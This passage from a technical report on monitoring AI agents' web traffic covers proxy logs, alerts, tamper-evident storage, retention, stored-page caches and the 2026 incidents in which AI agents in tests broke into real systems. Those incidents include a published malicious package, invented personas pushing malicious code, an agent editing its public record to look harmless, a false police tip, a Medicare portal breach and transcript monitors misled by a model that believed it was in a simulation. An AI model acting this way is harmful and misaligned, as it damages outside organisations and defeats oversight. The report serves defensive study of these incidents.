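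Browsers cause a different problem because one page may load scripts, fonts, pictures and advertisements from dozens of hosts. If a newspaper article contains a map from the flood agency's server, an agent that opens the article also contacts that server, though neither the model nor the user chose to. Modern browsers send a header called Sec-Fetch-Dest, which shows whether a request is for a page or a component such as an image. A decrypting proxy can copy this header into the record so that the operator can count page and component requests separately. The proxy should still record the component requests, because a script on a hostile page can use them to send data out.

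### Alerts

The same log can warn an operator before anyone complains. The simplest alert reports a host that no agent has contacted before. Similarly, when GitHub compares runs, it flags new domains, domains that have switched between allowed and blocked, and sudden increases in requests.

Alerting staff to every new host produces too many alerts. If 3% of the 120,000 entries in the June index involve a new host, staff receive 120 alerts a day and will soon stop reading them. Counting new registered domains instead of hosts removes many of these alerts. Counting new domains per run works better still, because contacting one unfamiliar site is usually part of an agent's job, but contacting fifty in an hour probably isn't. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets in one of Anthropic's test incidents,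 which almost any threshold would have caught.

An alert on bytes sent catches large uploads. The operator can compare each run with the usual volume for the same host, or look for runs that send more than they receive. The 21,300 bytes sent to the agency's form stand out against about 400 for an ordinary request, but a password or key in a query might add only 200 bytes to the roughly 82,000 sent in a run of 200 ordinary requests. No volume threshold can distinguish that quarter of one percent from normal variation, so preventing small leaks depends on the fetcher's rules about addresses.

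An operator can also sort hosts into categories and raise an alert when an agent contacts a host in a sensitive category. Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, is a good category to flag because few ordinary tasks need it. The *Incident Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes how an alert about Tor traffic led staff to the run responsible, whose transcript they then reviewed. Government sites are another useful category, and many have endings such as .gov or .gov.uk. Some public bodies use ordinary domains, which someone has to add by hand.

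These alerts all come after an agent has sent at least one request. Anthropic has added a classifier that acts earlier. When it detects that a model has unexpectedly obtained internet access or is trying to escape a test environment, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A classifier can make mistakes, but a network log still records the requests it lets through.

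### Requests that go through a relay

If an agent reads the flood records through a page translator, the proxy records the translator's host, and the agency's own log contains the translator's address. A search of the proxy log for the agency's domain finds nothing, so the operator would mistakenly tell the agency that no agent had read the records.

Part of the remedy is a category for relays, which would include translators, link shorteners and web archives. The operator records full addresses for these hosts, because a relay's address often contains the address of the page it will fetch:

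```
https://translate.example/page?url=https://data.example.org/floods
```

The indexing program can extract the second address and create an extra entry under data.example.org, marked as indirect. A search to answer the agency's question then returns this run with the others. This method fails if the agent sends the target in the body of a request that the proxy didn't store, or if nobody realised that the site was a relay. Refusing known relays is safer wherever the agent's task allows it.

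Tool servers and package services inside the operator's network hide the final host in the same way. Each needs a log with the same fields, including the run identifier, and the operator should add that log to the same index.

### What the agent did at the site

A host name cannot show whether a visit was harmless. The log lists the agency's site both for a buyer who reads the records and for an agent that tries to change them. CNCF similarly says that its design records an agent's network behaviour, not its intent. The request method and path help only to a degree. The agents that posted on a German wiki used access meant only for reading, so an operator could not have relied on the method alone to find those posts. Hundreds of requests to editing pages would have been a better clue.

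The operator can keep the full address, and perhaps the body, of each request to a sensitive host. Sensitive hosts might include government sites, banks, health services and any host where the agent has an account. Keeping this much for every host would give the operator a detailed history of what its users read, bought and worried about, and would add little useful information for hosts that only serve fonts or software packages.

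### Keeping the log away from the agent

An agent that can write to its own log can alter it. AISI describes an agent whose proposed code change was challenged in public. The agent then edited its earlier activity on a public website to make it appear harmless. A log that it could write to would have been just as easy to edit.

The proxy should write the log outside the sandbox and immediately send each record to append-only storage, where records can be added but not changed or deleted. The storage should belong to a different account from the machines that run the agents. Otherwise, an agent that broke into the proxy's account could delete the whole log, along with the evidence of how it got in.

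A hash chain makes tampering easier to detect. The storage program computes a hash for each record from the record's contents and the previous hash:

```
hash(n) = H( hash(n-1) + record(n) )
```

Here H is the hash function and the plus sign joins two pieces of text. If somebody changes record 500, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one. An intruder with enough access could recalculate the rest of the chain or delete its last records, so the operator should copy the latest hash to a separate system every hour. A chain cannot be used to detect requests that the proxy never recorded.

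Agents should not be able to read the log. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) lists workflow logs among the places where an agent following hostile instructions could look for passwords and keys. OpenTelemetry advises against recording all headers, because they can contain sensitive information, and asks operators to choose explicitly which ones to keep. The log should never include the Cookie or Authorization headers.

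Logs can also carry hostile instructions. The path and query of each request come from the agent or the page it is reading, and the proxy stores them unchanged. An AI agent reviewing the log might therefore read an instruction that someone placed in a URL. GitHub recommends having AI agents analyse its audit reports, which is a practical way to get through a large log, but the reviewing agent should have no web access and no permission to change anything, and a person should check the records behind its conclusions.

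### How long to keep it

A log of addresses is private data about users, and a year of queries like the one about Weir Lane would reveal a great deal. Existing software takes very different positions on this:

| Software | What it keeps | What the operator loses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry's general rules | Full addresses, without passwords and certain signatures | Very little |
| OpenTelemetry's .NET instrumentation | Addresses with every query value replaced by an asterisk | The search terms |
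| OpenClaw | No addresses at all | Which sites the agent reached |

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for network spans emitted by .NET* (Microsoft's programming platform) describes replacement as the default, which is a good starting point for most operators. The flood request would become "/floods?town=\*&street=\*", which identifies the page but not the street. *Audit history*, from the open-source agent OpenClaw, describes a record of which agent ran, when, which tools it used and how the run ended. That record protects users well but would be useless to the flood agency.

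Deleting different parts of the log at different times is a reasonable compromise. An operator might choose this schedule:

| Data | Kept for |
|---|---|
| Full addresses on ordinary hosts | 30 days |
| Full addresses on sensitive hosts | 1 year |
| Request records without query values | 6 months |
| Index of hosts and runs | 2 years |

The retention periods are a matter of judgement, but an operator that deleted everything after 60 days could not have answered the agency's question, which arrived in September. Transcripts need a compatible schedule, because if the operator deletes them after a month, the index returns a list of runs that nobody can examine. The operator can avoid storing every user's conversations for a year by keeping transcripts longer only for runs that contacted a sensitive host or set off an alert.

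The log also doesn't have to include users' names. The operator can record only the run identifier and keep the table that links runs to users in a separate system with its own permissions. An employee replying to the agency can then confirm that run r-02718 read the flood records in June without learning who was buying the house.

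## How quickly do operators find out which sites their agents have reached?

The invented operator answered the flood agency's question with one search and about 20 minutes of reading. In the documented cases of 2026, real operators took between three days and more than seven months to find out what an agent had done on somebody else's system. Most learned of it by reading old transcripts, and several began reading only because another company had disclosed an incident.

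The owner of an affected site waits through two delays. The detection delay lasts from the agent's action until the operator discovers it, and the notification delay lasts from that discovery until the operator tells the owner.

| Case (2026) | Agent acted | Operator found it | Notice to the owner | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, hacking test | 25–28 July | 28 July | Before AISI published | Alert on outgoing Tor traffic |
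| Anthropic, three hacking tests | From April | 24 July | 27 July | Review of 141,006 runs |
| Anthropic, fourth hacking test | January | August or early September | By 9 September | Collecting transcripts for METR |
| Anthropic, police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | Wider transcript review |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Review of past runs |
| OpenAI, New South Wales fire data | June | 29 September | About 2 October | The same review |
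| US Department of Education site | 17 June | Unknown | 25 September | Outside researchers' study of a public web archive |

The table probably makes detection look faster than it is, because it can include only incidents that somebody found and published. News' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026) relays an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of incidents in September, many of them not yet public. Axios relied on unnamed sources, and its count is a poor measure of harm because it includes failed attempts and tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

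### An alert after three days

AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times, using seven models and two simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to argue for it.

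Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes of the alert on Tor traffic, and within an hour they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. This is by far the fastest response in the table, but it is measured from the alert, and the agents had been active since 25 July.

AISI was also fortunate to get an alert at all. The alert came from general security monitoring, and was triggered because the agent used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. Ordinary connections to GitHub would not have looked suspicious, because AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access. AISI accepts that monitoring designed for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

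Two people outside AISI also grew suspicious. One of the project's maintainers refused the code, and a member of the public opened it in an isolated environment because it looked malicious. Both were dealing with an invented identity, so they had no obvious way to contact the operator.

The alert led staff to one run. Over the following hours and days, AISI used an automated scan of the transcripts and expert reading to find out what had happened in the others. This is manageable with 122 runs, but Anthropic had more than a thousand times as many to review.

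### Offline in the prompt, online in fact

Anthropic began looking for incidents two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. According to its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on 23 July and the company stopped all its hacking evaluations the same day. It had identified three incidents by the next day and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The earliest incident dated from April, months before the review began.

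All three happened in test environments built by Irregular, an outside company. The model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It was told it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines online. Six runs reached real systems belonging to three organisations, and in the most serious case the model got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.

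Operators can't rely on complaints to find out which sites their agents have reached. Anthropic and Irregular didn't know that the machines were online, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the intrusions. In another run, the model published a malicious package on PyPI. PyPI's automated defences removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 systems had installed it, but Anthropic learned of the incident only from its own review.

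Anthropic lists several measures that might have exposed the problem earlier, including checking every internet path before the tests and reviewing transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Some network logs evidently existed, but nobody had examined them closely enough.

The July review was also incomplete. To save time, Anthropic used an AI agent to search for transcripts of tests in which Claude could have had internet access, and the search missed a set of tests that had been online. Staff found the missing transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, the outside evaluator. They contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The review depended on knowing which environments were online, and the incidents had happened because the company was wrong about that.

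### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, or just under 2%. Claude reviewed these in the second stage. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

The first stage was a crude attempt to reconstruct a network log from text. A transcript can contain an address that the agent never contacted, which probably explains much of the gap between the 9.2 million flagged transcripts and the seven runs in the four incidents. Reading the flagged transcripts at five minutes each would have taken people about 770,000 hours, so Anthropic had little choice but to use a model.

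Finding the four known incidents again is a reasonable check on the search, though an easy one, because Anthropic already knew what they looked like. It is harder to know how well the search would find an unfamiliar kind of incident.

A model that reviews transcripts can also repeat the mistakes in them. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the run, and they would have missed the PyPI incident. Mythos 5 had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation, which led the monitors to conclude that nothing real was at stake. A connection log avoids this problem because it records the address the machine contacted, regardless of what the model wrote about it.

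### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Its task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* quotes the form, in which the model claimed to "recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". The model left the name and contact fields empty.

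Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). The police said they heard about it on 7 October. @IT's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* gives the date as 8 October and explains that Anthropic finished its technical checks first. Anthropic therefore took nine or ten days to notify the police after discovering the tip.

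The tip was on record the whole time, in Anthropic's transcript and on the police website, which had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. No one had a particular reason to check either record until Anthropic widened its review.

According to @IT, the review had concentrated on hacking tests that should have been offline. Anthropic later extended it to tests that use real websites, internal use of Claude, and training environments with internet access. Searching for unexpected internet access helps little in these cases, because the agent is supposed to be online and the problem is what it does there.

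Anthropic's October report includes other cases of this kind, all of which the company says had minimal real-world impact. @IT gives some of the details. An unreleased research model could not open a practice copy of a government application form, so it went to the real site and submitted the form there. In another test, Haiku 4.5 was told to fill in a form without submitting it, but submitted it because it expected a further confirmation page.

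### The Australian Medicare portal

In June, an OpenAI model was researching government spending per person on skin medicines in the Australian state of Victoria. It should have used public statistics. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it exploited a flaw in the Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records.

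Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and messages released to the Australian parliament:

| Australian Eastern Standard Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
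| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 14 September | Staff begin to test whether the flaw is real |

By Australian time, just under 83 days passed between the breach and the notice, about 54 before OpenAI documented the incident and 29 afterwards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) gives 84 days because it counts from the overseas date of the breach, 18 June, to the Australian date of the notice.

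OpenAI could have shortened the 29 days without any new technology. It says it wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, but now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*.

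The notice also caused delay. OpenAI emailed it to an address where members of the public report security flaws. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* quotes the email's opening sentence, which describes "a security vulnerability identified during our review of OpenAI model activity". A busy reader could easily take this for an ordinary bug report. Services Australia informed Australia's signals intelligence agency on 15 September but did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived.

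On 29 September, OpenAI discovered that agents had accessed non-public historical data on bushfires through a New South Wales government website in June. It told the state after a 48-hour review, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which cites the Guardian. Detection took at least 91 days, longer than in the Medicare case, but notification took only about three days, down from 29.

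OpenAI has detected some incidents much faster. On 15 May, an internal model looking for revenue data used access keys that other people had left exposed in public code, and one worked. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* reports that OpenAI discovered this ten days later.

### The cost of looking back

OpenAI's review covers 50 petabytes of records and costs more than 500,000 US dollars a day, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*. The company is using AI to work back through the records month by month, looking for unauthorised access to websites, changes to them, and the use of passwords and other credentials. By early October it had notified more than 100 organisations and expected to notify more.

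OpenAI says it errs on the side of notifying a site's owner when a model's activity exposes a possible security flaw, even if the information may have been public. This policy is sensible because the owner is usually better placed to judge whether a page was meant to be public. It also means there will be more notices than break-ins.

### What outsiders found in public records

Outside researchers found some incidents without access to any operator's records. The posts that the collusion.wiki researchers found on the German wiki were public, so anyone who knew where to look could have read them while the agents were still writing.

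The research lab Transluce and its collaborators studied records from services that agents had contacted on the way to other sites (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*). The records came from the scanning service urlquery.net and from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that captures pages on request. Arquivo.pt publishes the full address and time of each capture, so an agent that used the archive as a relay left a public record of each page it requested.

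On 17 June, agents made more than 200,000 requests through the archive to a US Department of Education site with school statistics. One request included a simple attempt to bypass the site's filters, which failed. Cable and colleagues reported it to the department on 25 September, 100 days later, and the department said it had observed no impact on its services.

The same records contained requests to websites of the White House, several federal departments, and agencies in five states. Cable and colleagues found no case in these records where agents obtained information that was not already public. But the method can detect only traffic that passed through these two services, so it misses requests that agents send directly to websites.

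### How certain is the attribution?

Judging by the addresses they requested, the agents were probably taking a test of web research and had no instructions to attack anything. DeepSearchQA, a set of research questions that Google published for testing AI agents, includes one about school counsellors and race-related bullying in four southern states during the 2017–2018 school year. The agents requested data for the measure of bullying, the year and the states that the question requires. This does not identify the operator, because anybody can download the questions.

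The evidence of the operator's identity is a tag beginning with "oai", which appeared in more than 10,000 of the requested addresses. Of the requests with this tag, 99.6% used the combination of values needed to answer the question. The tag most obviously suggests OpenAI, but only about 5% of all the requests had it, and anyone can add such a tag to an address.

The digits after "oai" in the tag make forgery less likely. In Cable and colleagues' published example, the digits match a time, counted in seconds since 1970, about 16 seconds before the archive recorded the page. A script probably generated the tag to make each address unique. A forger would have had to plant thousands of these tags in June, well before anyone was known to be looking for them in the archive.

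A News also reports that, according to Australia's prime minister, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents meddled with US government websites, but the report does not name the sites. Given all this evidence, OpenAI is very probably the operator. The company could settle the question by comparing the times in the archive with its own transcripts.

Attribution is much weaker in a Canadian case than in the wiki case, where the agents identified themselves as OpenAI's and the company later confirmed the incident. The archive recorded 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June, 13 of which contained attempted attacks. The agents were looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Cable and colleagues do not confidently attribute these requests to OpenAI, because the link is based on similar tactics in the same period.

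### Could logs or labels have shortened the delays?

How quickly operators find out can only be inferred, because nobody has compared the same incident with and without a log indexed by host, and the companies have published little about the network records they kept.

A log would probably have helped most in Anthropic's hacking tests. An environment that is supposed to be offline should contact no outside hosts, so any successful connection can trigger an alert without anyone having to judge whether the destination is suspicious. The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, so an hourly check could have caught them in progress, months before the transcript review did. But the log would have to cover the outer edge of the network, because a forward proxy records only the traffic that passes through it, and this traffic left by a route that neither company knew was open.

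In the Medicare case, the main benefit would have been a smaller search. Information Age reports that OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. If there were two billion, each with 200 requests of 300 bytes as in the invented log for June, the records would fill 120 terabytes, about 0.25% of the 50 petabytes. The real figure may well be lower, since many training runs probably don't use the network. A search for hosts ending in .gov.au would list the logged runs that had directly contacted an Australian government site. Staff or a model would still have to separate the break-ins from much ordinary research, but they could start with the runs in which a site had first refused the agent.

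This search might have saved OpenAI several weeks once it began to look, after the Hugging Face incident. Before then, it would have saved no time unless an alert had prompted someone to run it. An alert on every visit to a government site would be useless for research agents, which visit such sites all day for good reasons.

The police tip would have been hard to find by looking at hosts. The agent was visiting random pages, so nearly every host was new, and a rule that flagged government domains would have missed PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com. An alert on POST requests might have caught the tip if the agents submitted few forms. If they submitted thousands, blocking POST for this task would have been more practical and would have prevented the tip.

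A log might list the Department of Education requests only under the archive's name, but the operator could still notice 200,000 requests to a single web archive in one day.

Labels would probably have helped less, because they work only if someone at the receiving site checks for them. Services Australia and the police learned what had happened from the operators, and nothing suggests that either was checking its access logs for agents. In the AISI case, the label would have reached GitHub, but the project's maintainers could see only the account name.

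The "oai" tag passed through the archive because it was part of the address. The archive would not normally have passed on a label in the User-Agent header. An operator could add a run identifier to the address, but some sites reject or misread extra values, and a relay with write access could store them permanently.

Better records would have made an early notice to Services Australia more useful, though they would not have forced OpenAI to send one sooner. OpenAI could have sent the times and paths of the agent's requests on the day it found them. The agency could then have checked its own server logs while OpenAI was still working out what its model had done.

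## When can stored copies replace the live web?

Several of the agents in these incidents, including the one that broke into the Medicare portal, had tasks that required only reading. An agent that can read only stored copies can't harm a website in this way, because none of its requests reach the site. But a copy may be out of date, and many pages have no copy. Stored copies therefore work well for research in documentation, reference works and old news, but badly for booking a train or checking today's prices.

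### Who contacts the site?

The word "cache" covers several arrangements, and one of them, the ordinary shared HTTP cache, contacts live sites all the time. It sits in the operator's proxy and keeps the responses that pass through, so the second agent to request a page gets the first agent's copy. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to do this for encrypted pages. A site can set in a header how long a copy stays fresh. After that, the cache checks with the site whether the page has changed, and a 304 status code means the old copy is still good. This kind of cache exists to save time and reduce load, so it immediately fetches whatever it doesn't have, and it normally passes POST requests straight through.

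Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a small private cache of this type. According to unofficial documentation on Mintlify, it keeps content in memory for 15 minutes. If the agent opens the same address again within that time, it gets the stored copy without a network request.

To build a search index, the search provider's crawler visits pages in advance and stores their text. The agent sends its query to the provider, which answers from the store. In a test with recorded pages, the test's builders save each page with its stylesheets, images and scripts, then replay it to a browser from their own machine. The agent can click a link if the recording contains the page behind it. A fixed document collection is simpler because it contains just the text of a set number of documents. The agent reaches them through a search tool that runs on the researchers' computers.

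| Arrangement | Who contacts the site | When | What the agent can still cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared HTTP cache | The operator's proxy | On each miss, and when an old copy needs checking | Live requests, including POST, to any permitted site |
| Search index | The provider's crawler | Before the query, on the provider's schedule | Queries to the provider |
| Recorded pages | The builders of the test | While recording | Clicks and typing inside the recording |
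| Fixed collection | Whoever gathered the documents | Before the test | Searches on the researchers' machines |

The last column assumes that the agent has no other network access. If it also has a shell with open network access, it can ignore the stored copies and visit the live site. Using a web archive can also cause requests to the live site, because some archives capture pages on request. Arquivo.pt does this, so agents that used it still caused live requests to the Department of Education.

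### Cached search in current products

Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the terminal, answers web searches from an index that OpenAI maintains. This is the default in its standard sandbox modes, according to *Codex CLI Web Search Configuration* (Vaughan, 2026), part of an independent guide to the product. A live mode fetches pages from the open web instead. In June 2026 OpenAI added indexed mode, which combines live search queries with a restriction on opening pages (Vaughan, 2026, *Indexed Web Search*). The agent can learn that a new page exists, but it can open only addresses that OpenAI's server approves.

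OpenAI's services for developers have the opposite default. According to *Web search*, the guide to the search tool in the Responses API, searches use the live internet unless the developer turns this off. The Agents API guide, also titled *Web search*, describes live, cached and disabled modes, with live as the default.

| Product | Setting for stored pages only | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | `web_search = "cached"` | Stored pages in standard sandbox modes |
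| OpenAI's Responses API | `"external_web_access": false` | Live |
| OpenAI's Agents API | `"mode": "cached"` | Live |
| ChatGPT workspaces | Offline web search | Depends on the contract |
| Anthropic's fetcher | None documented | Stored copy if available, otherwise live |

The older version of OpenAI's search tool, `web_search_preview`, ignores the setting that limits search to stored pages, so a program may request stored pages and get the live web without any error. In ChatGPT, users may see no indicator that offline search is on, according to OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces*. The setting covers only search, and apps and connectors to outside services have their own permissions.

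Anthropic automatically caches fetched pages to improve speed and avoid repeated requests, and warns that the result may not be the latest version. Developers can't set a maximum age for the copy, but they can bypass the cache with the `use_cache` parameter, which is listed in the reference for Anthropic's Ruby library on RubyDoc.info. Anthropic says the parameter requires version 20260309 or later of the tool. Bypassing the cache gives a fresher page but no extra protection for the site, because it forces a live request.

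### From address to stored copy

An operator that builds its own store has to decide, for each request, whether a copy will do. Suppose the house buyer's agent follows a link from a newsletter to the flood records. The same page can have many addresses, so the cache first rewrites the address in a standard form:

```
Requested:   HTTPS://Data.Example.org:443/floods?town=Millford
             &street=Weir+Lane&utm_source=newsletter#map
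Normalised:  https://data.example.org/floods?street=Weir+Lane
             &town=Millford
```

The cache converts the host to lowercase, drops the default port number, and deletes "#map", which a browser uses only to scroll down the page. It removes the "utm_source" parameter, which identifies the newsletter the reader came from, and sorts the remaining parameters. It keeps capital letters in the path, because a server may treat /Floods and /floods as different pages.

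If the cache changes too little, it stores duplicates of the same page and misses copies it already has. Deleting too much makes it return the wrong page. For example, a rule that also removed "street" would give the house buyer the page for whichever street another agent had looked up first.

The full decision goes like this:

1. If the method is anything other than GET or HEAD, the cache refuses the request.
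2. It normalises the address and looks for a copy.
3. If the copy is a redirect, it starts again with the new address.
4. It compares the copy's age with the limit for that host.
5. If the copy is recent enough, it returns the page with the date of the copy and logs the request as cached.
6. Otherwise, it treats the request as a miss.

The age limit should depend on how often the source changes. If the agency updates its flood records once a month, the operator might allow 30 days. A copy made on 20 May is then 22 days old on 11 June, and the cache serves it. By 27 June it is 38 days old and counts as a miss. An operator that never contacts live sites may prefer to return it anyway, with a warning about its age. A page of train times might need a limit of a few minutes, so caching it would be of little use.

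Pages from behind a login don't belong in a shared store. If the proxy inserted a key or the browser sent a cookie, the response may contain one user's account details, and the next agent to request the same address would receive them. Sites can mark such pages as private, but not all do. It is safer to store only responses to requests sent without credentials.

### Three policies for a miss

The operator's policy for misses matters more to outside websites than the size of the store.

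| Policy | What the agent gets | What the site receives | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | An error | Nothing | Dangerous tests and work with private data |
| Queue for review | An error now, and perhaps the page later | One request after a person approves it | Repeated research on a stable set of sources |
| Fetch live | The page | A request at once | Ordinary browsing, where the aim is less traffic |

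For the operator with 10,000 runs and 2 million requests in June, a cache with a 90% hit rate answers 1.8 million requests. If the cache fetches misses live, the other 200,000 still go to the live web. If it refuses them, none do, but agents receive 200,000 errors, an average of 20 per run.

| Hit rate | Misses | Average per run | Runs without a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 200,000 | 20 | Practically none |
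| 99% | 20,000 | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 2,000 | 0.2 | 82% |

The last column assumes that each run makes 200 requests and that misses occur at random. In practice, misses cluster in runs on obscure subjects, so more runs would have no misses than the column shows. Even so, a 90% hit rate is much less adequate than it sounds for an agent that has to finish its task using only stored pages.

A high hit rate can also make a cache seem safer than it is if requests for uncached pages go to the live web. The cache holds popular pages, which are mostly harmless to read. A URL in which a model has included private data is almost certainly new, as is the URL of an attempted attack on a website, so the cache would forward both requests. A cache with a 90% hit rate would therefore keep the least worrying 90% of the traffic off the live web and forward much of what an operator wanted to stop.

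If a page has no stored copy and is fetched live, the request also shows the site's owner which page the agent chose, so a chain of links like Ayush Paul's would still work. Stored copies would hide these choices, but an attacker can always create new addresses that have no stored copy. An operator that fetches missing pages live therefore still needs all the fetcher's rules about addresses.

Reviewing every miss by hand would take too long. If agents request each missing page four times on average, 200,000 misses come to 50,000 separate pages, and at 30 seconds each a reviewer would need about 417 hours. Approving whole domains would take about 67 hours if the pages belong to 2,000 domains and each takes two minutes, but approving a domain like github.com admits pages by anyone with an account. A sensible reviewer would approve domains whose owner writes all the content and check individual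 pages on the rest. The reviewer also has to look at the query, because the crawler will send it to the site.

OpenAI's high-risk workloads may use only a service with cached content. They need the strictest policy for pages missing from the cache, because fetching those pages live on request would again give the agents indirect access to the internet.

### Fixed collections for testing

Developers usually compare their agents on public web-search tests. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic observed in October 2026 that these tests run on the live internet by default. One of them, BrowseComp, has 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find and easy to check. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) turned it into an offline test, *BrowseComp-Plus*, to find out how much of an agent's score comes from the model and how much from the search engine, which live tests can't separate.

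The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and asked it to find pages that supported every clue. They downloaded the pages, and 14 students spent more than 400 hours checking them. Many questions dropped out along the way:

| Step | Questions removed | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | – | 1,266 |
| o3 supplied no evidence | 124 | 1,142 |
| At least one page could not be downloaded | 137 | 1,005 |
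| The evidence failed human checks | 175 | 830 |

The third row gives some idea of how hard it is to store the web. One question in eight failed because a page was missing or would not download, although o3 had invented some of the addresses. To make the search difficult, Chen and colleagues had another model split each question into about seven simpler ones, searched Google for these and added the results as distractions. The collection has 100,195 documents, with about six pieces of evidence and 76 distractions for each question.

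They then tested several models with two search tools. BM25 is an older method that matches words. Qwen3-Embedding-8B is a language model that represents the meaning of each text as a list of numbers and looks for similar lists.

| Model | Correct with BM25 | Correct with Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% |

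These models are from 2025 and current ones would do better, but the difference between the columns still matters. A better search tool more than doubled the scores of two unchanged models. A developer who tests a new model on the live web in October and compares it with an old result from June may therefore be measuring the search company's improvements to its tool.

Changes in the live web make small differences between agents especially hard to interpret. *CAFE* (2026), which proposes a new way of training search agents, used BrowseComp-Plus because the search service behind the live test keeps changing, which limits controlled comparison. A small model trained with the new method scored 7.7%, compared with 6.8% for the same model trained with a common alternative. The gap is about seven questions out of 830 and could easily be chance, but changes in the web can't explain it, because both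 runs searched the same stored documents.

A collection built around a test's questions is tidier than the web, so *CORE* (2026) tested agents on three collections: the one from BrowseComp-Plus, about 6.1 million English Wikipedia articles from a copy dated 1 November 2023, and 553 million web documents that other researchers had gathered independently of the test. The web collection is about 5,500 times the size of the BrowseComp-Plus one and much closer to what an agent would search in practice.

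### Pages from a particular date

Some tests need the web as it was on a certain day. An agent asked to forecast an election, for example, must not read the result. Filtering search results by publication date can fail to prevent this, because a page can keep its original date after its owner has updated it.

*OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of engineering work, measured this leak with 150 resolved questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. When a model used search results from a stored snapshot, its forecasts were as good as the market's price on the cutoff date. When the results were only filtered by date, the model beat the market by 0.052 on the Brier score (the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome), probably because the results revealed the outcomes.

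The snapshot returned none of 1,100 objects created after their cutoffs, but an audit found later or undatable content in 3 of 300 searches for research papers and 1 of 300 searches for code libraries. Its ranking also slightly favoured work that became well known only later, about as much as live search did. A search tool's ranking can therefore give clues about the future even when every document predates the cutoff.

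### Test answers on the live web

An agent that can search the web during a test may find the test online. *Search-Time Data Contamination*, by Han, Mankikar and colleagues, defines this as a search that returns a source containing the test question, or a near copy, alongside its answer. The agent can then copy the answer without doing any research.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of contamination. In benchmark metadata leakage, the search returns an address containing the test's name or a question's number, which shifts the agent's search from the subject to the test even before it opens the page. In question-context leakage, the agent finds material about the question that narrows the search, such as a forum post discussing where to look. In explicit answer leakage, the agent retrieves the question and the correct answer together, which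 invalidates the test result.

A few leaked answers can change a ranking. If an agent can answer 60 of 100 questions by honest research and also finds published answers to ten of the 100, chosen at random, its score rises to about 64, because it would otherwise have failed about four of those ten. It then ranks above a competitor that honestly scores 62.

Agents can add to the leaked material. The agents that used Arquivo.pt left a public record of the values they had chosen to answer a test question, and those on the German wiki left thousands of posts that any later agent could open. It is unclear how much such traces have affected scores, but a test on live pages can become easier just because other agents took it first.

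An agent without live access may still find a test's answers if its stored pages were crawled from the open web after the test was published. The builders of a fixed collection can search it once for copies of the test questions and delete them, whereas a blocklist for live search needs constant additions.

### Do results on stored pages carry over?

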